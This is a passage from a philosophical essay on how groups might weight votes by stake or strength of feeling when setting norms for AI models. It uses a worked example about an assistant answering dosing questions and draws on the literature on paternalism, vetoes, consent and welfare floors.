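Other philosophers think paternalism is a matter of attitude. Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* describes Seana Shiffrin's view that people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment for someone else's because they think theirs is better. They must also be trying to influence that person's interests, or something else legitimately under that person's control. This doesn't require force. Refusing to help a friend build shelves is paternalistic if you refuse because you think the friend ought to learn carpentry and won't do so otherwise.

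Jonathan Quong counts an act as paternalistic only if it is an attempt to benefit someone, motivated by a negative judgment about their ability to look after their own good. Such abilities include practical reasoning, willpower and managing emotions. The weights aren't an attempt to benefit the campaigners, so the triage reply also answers a charge of paternalism based on this definition.

It doesn't work against Shiffrin's, which covers some acts that aren't for the person's own good. In one of Shiffrin's examples, a park ranger stops someone from attempting a difficult climb because an accident would leave the climber's spouse grief-stricken. Begon notes that few philosophers share Shiffrin's intuitions about such cases. But anyone who shares them will want to know whether the organizers have taken over a decision that belonged to the voter.

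Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, suggests a list of matters that are plausibly a person's own to decide, including their health, education, relationships, property, political affiliation and conception of the good. The weight of a person's vote on a rule for 100 people isn't on the list, and it would be odd to include it, since anyone who could set their own weight could decide the result alone. Choosing which side to support is much closer to political affiliation, and stake weights leave that choice to the voter. But a conception of the good is a person's view of what makes a life go well, and organizers who score campaigners by what ought to matter to them take over part of that judgment.

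Organizers can score how much other people have at stake without thinking badly of their judgment. Judges step aside from cases involving their relatives because they have a personal interest in the outcome, however good they are at law, and voters have the same kind of interest in their own scores. Quong thinks paternalists treat others as inferior by trusting their own abilities but not other people's. If organizers can't set their own scores either, they aren't giving themselves a privilege they deny to others.

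Organizers can also judge stakes by each person's own aims, in line with Angell and Huseby's emphasis on people's life plans. Gerald Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalists, who interfere only with the means people choose, from strong paternalists, who also interfere with their ends. A weak paternalist would restrain someone who tries to jump out of a window expecting to float to the ground, but not someone who jumps because they think it is important to be spontaneous. If organizers accept a patient's aim of keeping a job and question only how many working days the patient would lose under the referral rule, they disagree with the patient only about facts.

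But means and ends aren't always easy to tell apart. A campaigner may want doctors rather than machines to look after sick people only because the campaigner thinks it keeps patients safe, or may want it for its own sake. If it's for its own sake, organizers who defer to people's own aims may have to give the campaigner a score far above 1. The more organizers defer to people about what matters, the more stake weights resemble intensity weights.

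### When the score is lower than the claim

Suppose a campaigner asks for a stakes score of 9 because keeping machines out of medicine is their life's work, and the organizers give them a 1. Whether this is disrespectful depends on the organizers' reasons.

People who think the campaigner is exaggerating to gain votes distrust the campaigner's honesty, not the campaigner's ability to run their own life. Courts and insurers check people's claims for the same reason. People who think the campaigner has a fact wrong, such as whether a Yes would force the campaigner's organization to close, needn't have a low opinion of the campaigner. For Quong, recognizing that someone blamelessly lacks information isn't a negative judgment.

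But the organizers might accept that the campaigner is honest and well informed, and still think the campaigner's life would go just as well after a defeat. They would then be substituting their own judgment of the campaigner's good for the campaigner's. This isn't paternalism as Gerald Dworkin or Quong defines it, because they aren't doing it for the campaigner's benefit. But the objection still applies, because the substitution shows much of the disrespect that Shiffrin objects to.

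Users who grieved for GPT-4o could face the same treatment. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots had no measurable health benefit on average, and organizers might quote that result to someone who says GPT-4o kept them well. But an average can't show that this person is wrong, and they know far more about their own year with the model than the organizers do.

The organizers could defend the low score less insultingly by accepting that the norm matters enormously to the campaigner, but denying that this justifies more control over what patients can read. Scanlon took a similar view of the man with the monument. This defense needn't be paternalistic, because it rests on what people owe one another, not on what is good for the campaigner. But the weights would no longer measure everything that makes people's lives better or worse. If losing really would make each campaigner worse off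 by 9, a No would do more good in total, by 175 to 125, yet Yes would win the vote by 125 to 55. The organizers would have to defend their weights as fair, since they could no longer claim that the weights lead to the best outcome.

The organizers could also admit to some paternalism and argue that it is justified. According to Begon, even philosophers at the anti-paternalist end of the debate say only that paternalism is presumptively wrong, which leaves room for exceptions. Followers of Kant are often stricter. Gerald Dworkin explains that they think denying adults the right to make their own decisions, however mistaken, fails to respect them as rational agents. The organizers could reply that campaigners with low scores still make their own decisions, including how to vote, though a strict Kantian might not be satisfied. On the usual view, anyone who wants to treat a competent adult paternalistically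 has to justify it, so the organizers would need to show that the patients' claims outweigh the insult to the campaigners.

### Raising a weight and lowering one

Raising some people's weights is mathematically the same as lowering everyone else's. Scoring patients 9 and everyone else 1 gives the same result as scoring patients 1 and everyone else one-ninth. Either way, each patient has 5% of the total vote and each campaigner has about 0.6%.

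It matters whether a score is higher or lower than the one the person would give themselves. Suppose a patient thinks the norm matters only a little and gets a 9. The organizers have disagreed with the patient but given them more influence, which they can still use to vote No. A campaigner who asks for a 9 and gets a 1 has lost influence because other people rejected their account of their own life.

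Extra votes can still be unwelcome. Shiffrin thinks it can be paternalistic to give people options they have said they don't want. Sheintul gives the example of Sam, who tells his co-worker Amy that he dislikes reading for leisure and doesn't want a book for his birthday. Amy buys him one anyway, hoping he will come to enjoy reading more. Sheintul thinks Amy wrongs Sam by ignoring a decision that was his to make. Organizers can avoid Amy's mistake by letting patients turn down their extra votes. Even if eight of the ten patients kept only one vote each, Yes would still win 61 to 55.

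Raising weights also helps with adaptive preferences, such as those of patients who have learned to expect little. A group would have to show that these patients' preferences were adaptive before overriding them. Begon warns against assuming this about marginalized people and then ignoring what they want. But organizers can raise a patient's weight based on how far the patient lives from a specialist, without asking why the patient cares so little.

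Weighting votes by stake doesn't help people who vote for arrangements that harm them, because it makes those votes count for more. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call adaptive preferences a "particularly difficult" case and ask how a democracy should respond when women expressly support decisions that confirm their domination, but they don't give an answer. If the organizers discounted those votes for the women's own good, they would be judging what is in the women's interests as well as how much they have at stake, which would be paternalism on any of these definitions.

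### Whether intensity weights avoid the problem

Under intensity weights, nobody has to judge what is good for anyone else. People report how strongly they feel, and the organizers add up the reports. But the reports need a common scale, and the organizers have to make assumptions about people's feelings to choose one.

A campaigner's rating of 9 may reflect a stronger feeling than a patient's 3, or just a habit of using bigger numbers. Organizers who take the ratings at face value are assuming that the campaigner cares more. Rescaling everyone's ratings to the same total would remove any real difference in how much people care overall. Flanigan and colleagues note that assuming everyone's utilities have the same total is similar to assuming that everyone has identical stakes.

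Correcting a reported feeling can be even more presumptuous than correcting a reported stake. A patient could easily be wrong about how a referral rule would affect their health, but it is harder for them to be wrong about how much they mind, and nobody else is in a better position to know. Organizers who adjust the campaigner's 9 are disputing what the campaigner says they feel, even though they aren't judging what is good for the campaigner.

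A group that weights votes by how much people care could accept everyone's own report, but then people could gain votes by exaggerating. Intensity weights therefore have a real but limited advantage, because the group avoids judging what is good for people but still has to judge whether their reports are accurate. Of the rules considered so far, only equal votes let a group decide without scoring anybody.

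### Who should judge

AI companies already write the norms, and they have detailed records of how people use their products. They also make judgments about their users' well-being. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering), regardless of which model the user had selected. The following month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health. He acknowledged that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems.

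The reply about competing claims doesn't apply here, because OpenAI overrode a user's choice for that user's own sake. OpenAI's ownership of the models doesn't make the decision any less paternalistic. Quong gives the example of someone who refuses to lend a person £50 for fear that they will spend it on heroin. Lenders may do what they like with their own money, but the refusal is still paternalistic.

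Paternalism may be justified when someone is in acute distress. Soft paternalists leave voluntary choices alone, but in Mill's example of a person about to cross a damaged bridge, they would stop the person long enough to check that they know about the damage. Someone in a crisis may not be choosing voluntarily either. The case for overriding a user who knows the alternatives and prefers another model for talking about a bad week is much weaker.

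A company's motives are also hard to establish. Grill points out in *Paternalism by and towards Groups* (2018) that people who act together may have different reasons, which makes it harder to tell whether the action is paternalistic. One employee might support a restriction to protect users and another to avoid lawsuits. A company that scored its users' stakes would have a reason to score them low when it wanted to retire an expensive model and high when it wanted to keep a profitable companion feature.

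Users who reject the company's judgment can leave, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey think leaving is a poor substitute for having a say when a decision has to reflect people's interests in complex ways. The company can't tell from a canceled subscription which norm made the user leave or how much it mattered to them.

Outside experts would have fewer commercial interests, but they can supply only part of a score. A pharmacist can estimate how many days of pain a wrong dose causes, but can't use pharmacology to determine whether a particular patient would rather be in pain at work or comfortable at home.

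A citizens' panel could combine expert evidence with people's own values. *Affectedness-Proportional Multi-Criteria Participatory Decision-Making*, a conference paper, proposes a system in which a panel of experts and randomly selected citizens lists the interests that decisions can affect. A panel of randomly selected citizens then works out which of those interests each decision affects. Everyone also fills in a confidential profile with their values, preferences and facts such as their age, health and family status. A computer combines the panel's findings with each profile to calculate that person's voting weight.

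This is a sensible way to divide the judgment. In the earlier example, a patient's stake of 9 came from multiplying the importance of each interest by how much the norm affected it, then adding the results (10 × 0.7 for health plus 5 × 0.4 for work). Under a system like this one, the patient could supply the 10 and the 5, and the panel could supply the 0.7 and the 0.4, so nobody would tell the patient how much health should matter.

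The panel's hardest judgment is which interests to list. If it includes "keeping assistants out of medicine", a campaigner can give that interest a 10 and get a high weight. If it doesn't, the panel has decided that something central to the campaigner's life doesn't count. The panel can still explain the omission as a limit on people's claims over one another, and a general list is easier to defend than a verdict on one person.

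The system would also need a lot of personal data. Angell and Huseby acknowledge that collecting information on how decisions affect people might intrude too far on their privacy. An AI company could infer much of it from users' conversations, so users wouldn't have to fill in forms, but this might intrude on their privacy even more.

Under the conference paper's proposal, these weights would apply only to executive decisions. Legislation would keep equal votes, because the public tends to see equal political rights as a sign of equal moral worth. Adopting a whole AI constitution looks more like legislation, while a decision about one default, such as how an assistant handles dosing questions, is closer to executive action.

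Finally, people could make the case for their own stakes. A patient might show that the nearest specialist is three hours away, and a campaigner might show that they would lose their job if the campaign failed. This lets people speak first about their own lives, but it favors those with time and paperwork, which a patient with two jobs may lack. A panel could reduce the burden by giving everyone in a group a standard score and letting individuals appeal for a higher one. The panel should also listen to people before arguing with them. George Tsai, whose work Begon discusses, thinks that even offering someone good reasons can be paternalistic if it pre-empts their own thinking.

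Whoever judges stakes will need criteria they can explain to the people they score. Brighouse and Fleurbaey demand "publicly defensible ways" of measuring moral competence. They don't apply this test to stakes, but it makes sense wherever a score could humiliate people or reflect prejudice. Distance from a specialist passes easily, because anyone can check it and living far from a hospital isn't shameful. Stakes would be harder to judge for a norm on companion chatbots. Lonely users may have the most at stake, but the organizers could give them extra votes only by classifying them as lonely.

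Publishing the criteria isn't enough to make them defensible. Gerald Dworkin notes that subliminal health messages on television might still be objectionable even if the government announced them in advance. People's views on what is acceptable may also depend on who benefits. Dworkin describes experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum (2015) on nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. People on the political left and right mostly supported nudges when the examples suited their own politics and opposed them when they suited the other side's. Campaigners might object less to scoring stakes if the scores favored them, so it would help to agree on a list of interests before anyone proposes a norm on dosing.

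### How rough the judgment can be

Organizers can make fewer intrusive judgments if rough scores are good enough. Flanigan and colleagues suggest that people's stakes may be measurable only to within an order of magnitude. The dosing example leaves a lot of room for error. If the other scores stay the same, No wins only if each patient's stake falls from 9 to below 2, each campaigner's rises from 1 to above about 5.7, or each other user's rises from 1 to above 15. The other users' scores hardly matter because their votes are almost evenly split.

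The organizers could also be wrong about the stakes of both patients and campaigners. If each patient's stake is p and each campaigner's is c, Yes gets 10p + 35 votes and No gets 15c + 40, so Yes wins if p is greater than 1.5c + 0.5.

| Each patient's stake | Yes wins if each campaigner's stake is below |
|---|---|
| 9 | 5.7 |
| 7 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 |

Errors in opposite directions shrink the margin faster. If a patient's stake is really 5 and a campaigner's is really 3, the vote should be tied at 85 each.

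The organizers may not need numbers this detailed. They could give three votes to anyone with a high stake and one vote to everyone else. If only the patients qualified, Yes would win by 65 to 55. If the patients had two votes each instead of three, the result would be a tie.

The organizers also don't have to be right about every individual. If eight campaigners successfully appealed to be given a patient's score of 9, Yes would still win by 125 to 119, though a ninth successful appeal would change the result. The organizers could therefore accept some doubtful claims instead of telling people that they are wrong about their own lives.

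In a closer vote, the organizers can't raise the campaigners' scores as far without changing the result. Suppose there are 30 campaigners instead of 15, and the 60 other users split 28 for and 32 against. With the original scores, Yes wins by 118 to 62, but No would win if each campaigner's stake were above about 2.9. With three votes for each patient and one for everyone else, No wins by 62 to 58. To justify a Yes result, the organizers would have to show that losing harms a campaigner less than about a third as much as it harms a patient, which requires the kind of detailed judgment that critics find paternalistic. Flanigan and colleagues accept that organizers sometimes can't make a publicly acceptable case for giving one group extra weight. When Brighouse and Fleurbaey face the same difficulty in measuring the competence of ordinary adults, they treat everyone equally.

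## Rules that combine stake and strength of feeling

A group that sees some merit in both measures could score everyone on each and combine the scores into a single weight. The simplest formulas give different results for the dosing example.

### Four formulas

| Each person's weight | Patient | Campaigner | Other user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake times intensity | 27 | 9 | 1 | Yes, 305 to 175 |
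| Lower of the two | 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes, 65 to 55 |
| Average of the two | 6 | 5 | 1 | No, 115 to 95 |
| Higher of the two | 9 | 9 | 1 | No, 175 to 125 |

Multiplying fits the view that strong feelings should count to the extent that someone has a stake. A person with no stake or no feeling about the issue gets no votes. The patients win because they have a large stake and care a fair amount. But multiplying can count the same thing twice. If someone's stake doubles and they care twice as much as a result, their weight quadruples. Taking the square root of each product would fix this, though Yes would then win by only about 87 to 85. If the patients had learned to expect little, and had an intensity of 1 each instead of 3, they would lose under simple multiplication by 175 to 125.

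Taking the lower score gives extra voice only to people with both a large stake and a strong preference. This formula is the hardest to exploit, because a campaigner who claims an intensity of 9,000 still has a weight of 1, and overestimating the patients' stakes makes no difference. But it disadvantages people who have lowered their hopes. If each patient's intensity fell to 2, the vote would be tied at 55 each.

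Averaging treats stake and intensity as separate grounds for having a say, so a lot of one can make up for a lack of the other. The campaigners' strong feelings nearly make up for their small stakes, and there are more of them. But a group can weight the two unequally, and Yes wins if stake gets more than about 61% of the weight.

If a rule uses the higher of a person's scores for stake and strength of feeling, a high score on either is enough to give them a high weight. A group might choose this rule if it mainly worries about overlooking someone with a serious claim. But the rule makes a campaigner's vote count as much as a patient's, and anyone can get a high weight by claiming to care.

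Three of these results also depend on how the organizers number the scales. Both scales run to about 9 in the example, but a 9 for stake and a 9 for intensity measure different things. If the organizers halve every intensity score, the lower score now gives No by 35 to 32.5, the average gives Yes by 78.75 to 71.25, and the higher score gives Yes by 125 to 107.5. Only multiplication gives the same result as before, because halving every intensity halves every product. A group that uses one of the other formulas therefore has to defend an exchange rate between how well someone's life goes and how much they want something.

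A formula can also multiply the effects of its terms even though it looks like an average. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, sets weights for seven stakeholder groups, including affected communities, technical experts and industry representatives. It adds up terms for each group's priorities, expertise and impact, then makes the group's weight proportional to the exponential of that total, so adding to the total multiplies the weight. If one group's impact term is 3 points higher than another's and their other terms are equal, it gets about 20 times the weight.

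### A stake to get in and a budget to divide

A group can avoid setting an exchange rate between stake and feeling by using them at different steps. In *Double Voting*, Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) ask why dual citizens may vote in two countries when nobody may vote twice in the same election. They argue that democratic equality requires everyone to have equal power over the world through voting. Ideally, in their view, people could vote wherever a decision affects their interests, but everyone's votes would add up to the same total. Someone with property in Australia and the United States would cast part of a vote in each.

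Goodin and Tanasoca expect people to divide their votes according to the size of their stakes, but voters can follow their feelings instead. Suppose each of the 100 people has one vote to divide among dosing, eviction notices and job applications. The patients have a stake of 9 in dosing and 1 in each of the other two issues, and everyone else has a stake of 1 in all three. If they all divide their votes by stake, each patient puts about 0.82 of a vote on dosing and everyone else puts a third. Yes wins on dosing by 19.8 to 18.3.

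If the campaigners put their whole vote on dosing, No wins by 28.3 to 19.8. If the patients did the same, they would still lose by 28.3 to 21.7. Concentrating on one norm triples a campaigner's influence on it. Under quadratic voting with equal credits, it would increase that influence by about 73%, because each additional vote takes more credits than the last.

Angell and Huseby object that equal voting power is the wrong goal. They imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. France has more influence in the world than Sweden, so Albert's vote gives him more power over the world. Both then fall in love with people in Australia and start visiting, so Australian border rules begin to matter to them. Equalizing their power over the world would mean giving Albert's vote in Australia less weight than Brita's, although the border rules affect his life as much as hers.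 Angell and Huseby call this "resource fetishism" because it equalizes voting power for its own sake rather than for the control it gives people over their lives.

A similar problem arises even when everyone votes on the same set of norms. Someone who is a patient, a tenant and a job applicant has a stake of 9 in each of the three norms but can put only a third of a vote on each, while a person with one large stake can put 0.82 of a vote on that norm.

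Goodin and Tanasoca suggest that having more interests is like having an expensive taste for voting power. Angell and Huseby reply that giving one person extra say in a decision takes nothing away from people the decision doesn't affect. This reply is good for Australian border rules but weaker for a norm that applies to everyone, because one person's extra votes then dilute everyone else's.

The fixed budget has a practical advantage, because officials need to know only whether people have a stake, not how large it is. Angell and Huseby set this advantage aside because Goodin and Tanasoca present their rule as an ideal. The advantage would matter more to a company that has to run the vote, since the company could avoid collecting much of the personal data that stake weights require.

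### Effects from a panel, values from the person

*Affectedness-Proportional Multi-Criteria Participatory Decision-Making*, the proposal presented at a European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR) conference, combines stake and strength of feeling in a single weight. A citizens' panel works out which interests a decision affects, and people fill in profiles with their objective characteristics and their own values. The proposal starts from the idea that people in a democracy both make decisions and live with the results, so a fair process should respect their will as well as their welfare.

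If the computer multiplies the importance a person gives each interest by the panel's estimate of the effect on it, it applies the multiplication formula to interests instead of norms. This limits what people can gain by exaggerating, because rating an interest as highly important adds little weight where the panel finds a small effect. But a patient who cares less about health loses influence. In the earlier calculation, reducing the importance of health from 10 to 5 would lower the patient's weight from 9 to 5.5, even if the norm would cause just as much pain.

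People describe their values in general, not their feelings about a particular norm, so a patient who has never heard of the dosing norm can still get a high weight. The proposal is also meant to take account of people who don't take part, including people outside the community. For that, the group would need a trustee to cast those people's votes, in addition to a computed weight.

### Weighing other people's stakes before voting

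Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers keeping votes equal and having voters weigh the claims themselves. Each citizen has two roles. As claim-makers, citizens say what they want, based partly on how the decision affects them. As adjudicators, they weigh everyone's claims in proportion to how much the decision affects each claimant, then cast one vote each.

If all 100 people did this using the stakes in the dosing example, each would find claims worth 125 for Yes and 55 for No, and everyone would vote Yes. With equal votes, No wins by 55 to 45, so Yes would win if only six No voters changed sides. Forty of the 55 No voters are ordinary users who barely care about the norm, and some of them might well change their minds after hearing from a patient.

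Under this approach, no official gives a campaigner a score of 1. Voters still judge one another's stakes, but they do so privately, so nobody can check their judgments or appeal against them. The result depends on voters' good faith and on whether they hear from the people most affected. Voters give less weight to a patient who stays silent than to one who speaks, so organized groups keep some of their advantage.

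A cultural funding committee in Winterthur, Switzerland, tried a more formal way to separate the two roles. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how 38 residents, chosen by lot, considered 121 proposals. The residents first agreed on eight kinds of impact they wanted the money to have and decided how much each should count. Small groups judged the proposals against these aims, and then each resident voted by giving points.

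Each resident had an equal virtual budget, while each group's budget depended on the importance of its aims. The committee funded a proposal only if its supporters could cover the cost together, paying in proportion to their support. For example, three supporters who gave a 600-franc project 1, 2 and 3 points would pay 100, 200 and 300 francs, if they had enough left. In total, 43 projects received 378,901 francs. Each had a "voting receipt" showing how much of its support came from individuals and how much from groups.

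The groups judged effects on the community, not how much their own members had at stake, so the method is closer to Tanasoca's adjudication than to a stake-weighted vote. It also needs a budget and a list of priced projects, so it would suit a decision about which AI safety work to fund better than a choice between Yes and No on dosing.

People with little at stake could also delegate their votes under liquid democracy, which lets each voter either vote on an issue or give their vote to someone else. *Proportionality in Liquid Democracy and Representative Democracy*, by Ade, Michelini and Vigiani, models voters whose uncertainty about an issue depends on their stakes in it. It proves that in this model liquid democracy, unlike representative democracy, gives more weight to people with higher stakes. Real voters might instead delegate to whoever campaigns hardest. If all 75 of the other users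 delegated their votes, the patients would need 41 of them to win, and the campaigners would probably be better at getting them.

### Vetoes and rights for extreme stakes

Weighted votes may not protect someone with an enormous stake. Suppose an assistant could help users find a stranger's current address. This would be slightly useful to 1,100 people, each with a stake of 1, but would endanger one person hiding from a violent former partner. If that person's stake is 1,000, they lose the vote by 1,100 to 1,000. Raising their score would help in this vote, but a larger group could still outvote them.

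Angell, who suggested that a severe allergy might justify a veto over dinner, credits the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius with the point that a weighted version of the all-affected principle explains such vetoes better than an unweighted one. If votes are proportional to stakes, a person gets closer to having a veto as their stake grows compared with everyone else's. In a group of 100, someone with a stake of 99 has half the votes if everyone else has a stake of 1.

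Vetoes can also stop a group from deciding anything. Levy and O'Flynn write in *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring* that constitutions that give vetoes to ethnic or national groups, such as those of Northern Ireland and Bosnia, have often led to severe deadlock. They consider using umpires to deal with it. In the dosing example, the patients whom an explanation would help and those whom it would hurt could block each other's preferred option, which would leave the current rule in force.

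A right, by contrast, removes an option before anyone votes, so the person in hiding wouldn't have to learn about the vote, prove that they were in danger or feel strongly about the norm. However, somebody has to define the right in advance and decide when it applies. If a group creates rights for moderate stakes as well as extreme ones, it will have little left to vote on.

### Consent weighted by stake

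*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) starts from the demanding principle that nobody should be bound by a commitment they didn't authorize. Under its formal rule, a decision is authorized if the people who consent to it hold at least a chosen share of the total stakes of everyone it affects. In the dosing example, the people who support Yes hold 125 of the 180 units of stake, or about 69%, which would meet a two-thirds threshold but not a three-quarters one.

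Farzulla's principle requires 100% consent, which gives everyone with any stake a veto, regardless of its size. Farzulla describes lower thresholds as relaxations of the principle, not versions of it. In the dosing example, neither Yes nor No could get everyone's consent, but the assistant still has to choose one. Farzulla points out that doing nothing leaves the default in place, so whoever designed the default is part of the decision.

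The rule records feeling only as a yes or no, so reluctant acceptance counts the same as enthusiasm. Farzulla also warns against treating silence as consent, so a company using this rule couldn't assume that users who ignored a survey had agreed to its norms.

Farzulla also doubts that all stakes belong on one scale. Besides the problems of exaggeration and of comparing different people, a scale based on money can miss dignity, rights and irreversible harm. Where stakes can't be compared, Farzulla thinks it may be more honest to report each group of affected people separately than to combine everyone's stakes into one total. Any rights that shouldn't be traded off have to come first, because otherwise enough small benefits could outweigh the danger to the person in hiding.

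When the stakes are uncertain, Farzulla recommends checking whether the result holds for all plausible scores. If a patient's stake could be anywhere from 5 to 9 and a campaigner's from 1 to 3, Yes gets between 50% and 69% of the total. Yes never falls behind No, but it reaches two-thirds under only some of the estimates, so a group that requires two-thirds should treat the result as unresolved.

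### Limits on harm in AI training

A developer can also protect people by setting a minimum for how well a model must serve them. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimate each person's preferences from their choices between options, then combine those preferences with a model's average behavior to calculate the person's "welfare" under that model. A score of zero means the person does as well as if the model had chosen at random. Their method finds the model with the highest total welfare among those that keep everyone above a chosen minimum. It can also set minimums for groups.

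Suppose the intensity scores in the dosing example represent preferences, and the assistant can answer some dosing questions and refuse others. Without a floor, it would refuse them all, because the total preference for No is stronger. A patient's welfare would then be -1.5, compared with 1.5 if the assistant always answered. If a rule limits a patient's loss to half the maximum possible gain, the floor is -0.75, and the assistant must answer at least a quarter of the questions. A developer would presumably choose the safest quarter rather than a random one.

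Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Here, the floor is equivalent to counting each patient's preferences about 4.7 times. The developer chooses the floor, which determines the weight. Because this floor is a share of each patient's own best result, it would require the same amount of explaining whether the patients' intensity was 1 or 9. It therefore protects people with weak preferences without comparing their feelings with anyone else's.

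Strict floors for everybody leave little room to favor either side of a single disputed norm. If nobody could lose more than 5% of their own best result, the assistant would have to explain between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, which is close to tossing a coin. A group could instead reserve floors for people with large stakes and use intensity for the rest of the decision, though Wojtowicz and colleagues don't propose this.

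Some of their other rules are strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. These rules achieve this by counting only which option people favor on each question, not how strongly they favor it. In one, called random dictatorship, the model answers each question as a randomly chosen person would want. The model would explain dosing 45% of the time, and a campaigner who exaggerated their feelings would gain nothing. Under certain assumptions, ordinary training on anonymous human ratings has the same effect, on average, as following a randomly chosen rater.

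Discarding strength brings back Dahl's problem of the intense minority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly a random dictatorship can do compared with the highest possible total welfare. The worst cases arise when a few people care enormously and almost everyone else leans slightly the other way. They also calculated the losses on four sets of real choices:

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Choices predicted correctly |
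|---|---|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Which AI answer is better | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Who should get donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in a crash | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides, so a margin of 1 would mean that everyone agreed. Losses were smaller where people agreed more. The extreme case in the proof didn't arise, but the losses were still substantial. The figure for vehicle crashes is the least reliable, because the estimated preferences predicted people's choices only a little better than a coin toss.

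When the researchers maximized total welfare, imitated ordinary training or used a random dictatorship, some of the 2,387 people who had rated the AI answers did worse than under a random model. Floors prevented this, but stricter floors lowered average welfare. A few people with unusual preferences caused most of that loss, and everyone else would have done better if those few had been left out of the data. A developer judged on average satisfaction would therefore have a reason to exclude the people floors are meant to protect.

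"Welfare" and "harm" here mean satisfied and frustrated preferences. The raters compared answers, and nobody measured how the answers affected their lives. A campaigner who hates the idea of dosing advice would count as harmed by it, so who gets a floor matters as much as how high the floor is. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting floors gives someone power, but they don't say who should have it.

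### Matching the rule to the norm

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that groups may need different weights at different stages of AI development, such as deciding whether to build a system, labeling its data and choosing what to train it for. They think the public should help set those weights, perhaps through a council that takes expert advice, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override everyone else. By the same reasoning, groups may need different weights for different kinds of norms.

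If a norm could expose a few people to severe or irreversible harm, as the address search could, rights should take priority over any vote. No voting weight reliably protects a very small group, and the people in danger may never hear about the vote.

Weighting votes by stake suits the dosing question, because the stakes are large, very unequal and fairly easy to check. Two or three levels of weight would be enough. Multiplying those weights by strength of feeling would also produce a Yes, but the result would then depend on whether the patients still hoped for anything better. If the group can't agree on scores, it can keep votes equal and make sure everyone hears from patients before voting.

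Tanasoca's approach fits better for a norm on companion chatbots, where weighting votes by stake could mean classifying people as lonely. This is because nobody has to reveal their own stake to get a heavier vote. A floor for a whole group could also help if researchers can estimate its members' preferences without publicly identifying them.

For matters of taste, such as how often an assistant makes jokes, people should have their own settings where possible. If a group has to choose several shared defaults, giving each member equal voting credits is reasonable. The stakes are small and similar, so strength of feeling is the most useful information left.

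An equal budget also makes sense for a whole constitution if people's stakes roughly balance out across its norms. Where they don't, people who depend on an assistant for many things need extra protection. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) points out that a decision rule for an AI system is reusable, so it matters how the rule treats voters across all its decisions. Someone on the losing side of a norm may lose again in every conversation it covers. If the norm can vary by case, a floor can ensure that the same people don't lose every time.

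People will disagree about which kind of norm they are voting on. The campaigners could call dosing a moral question and ask for equal votes, which would give No, while the patients could call it a question of unequal stakes and ask for weighted votes, which would give Yes. A group should therefore decide how to classify norms before it knows which norm it will vote on next.
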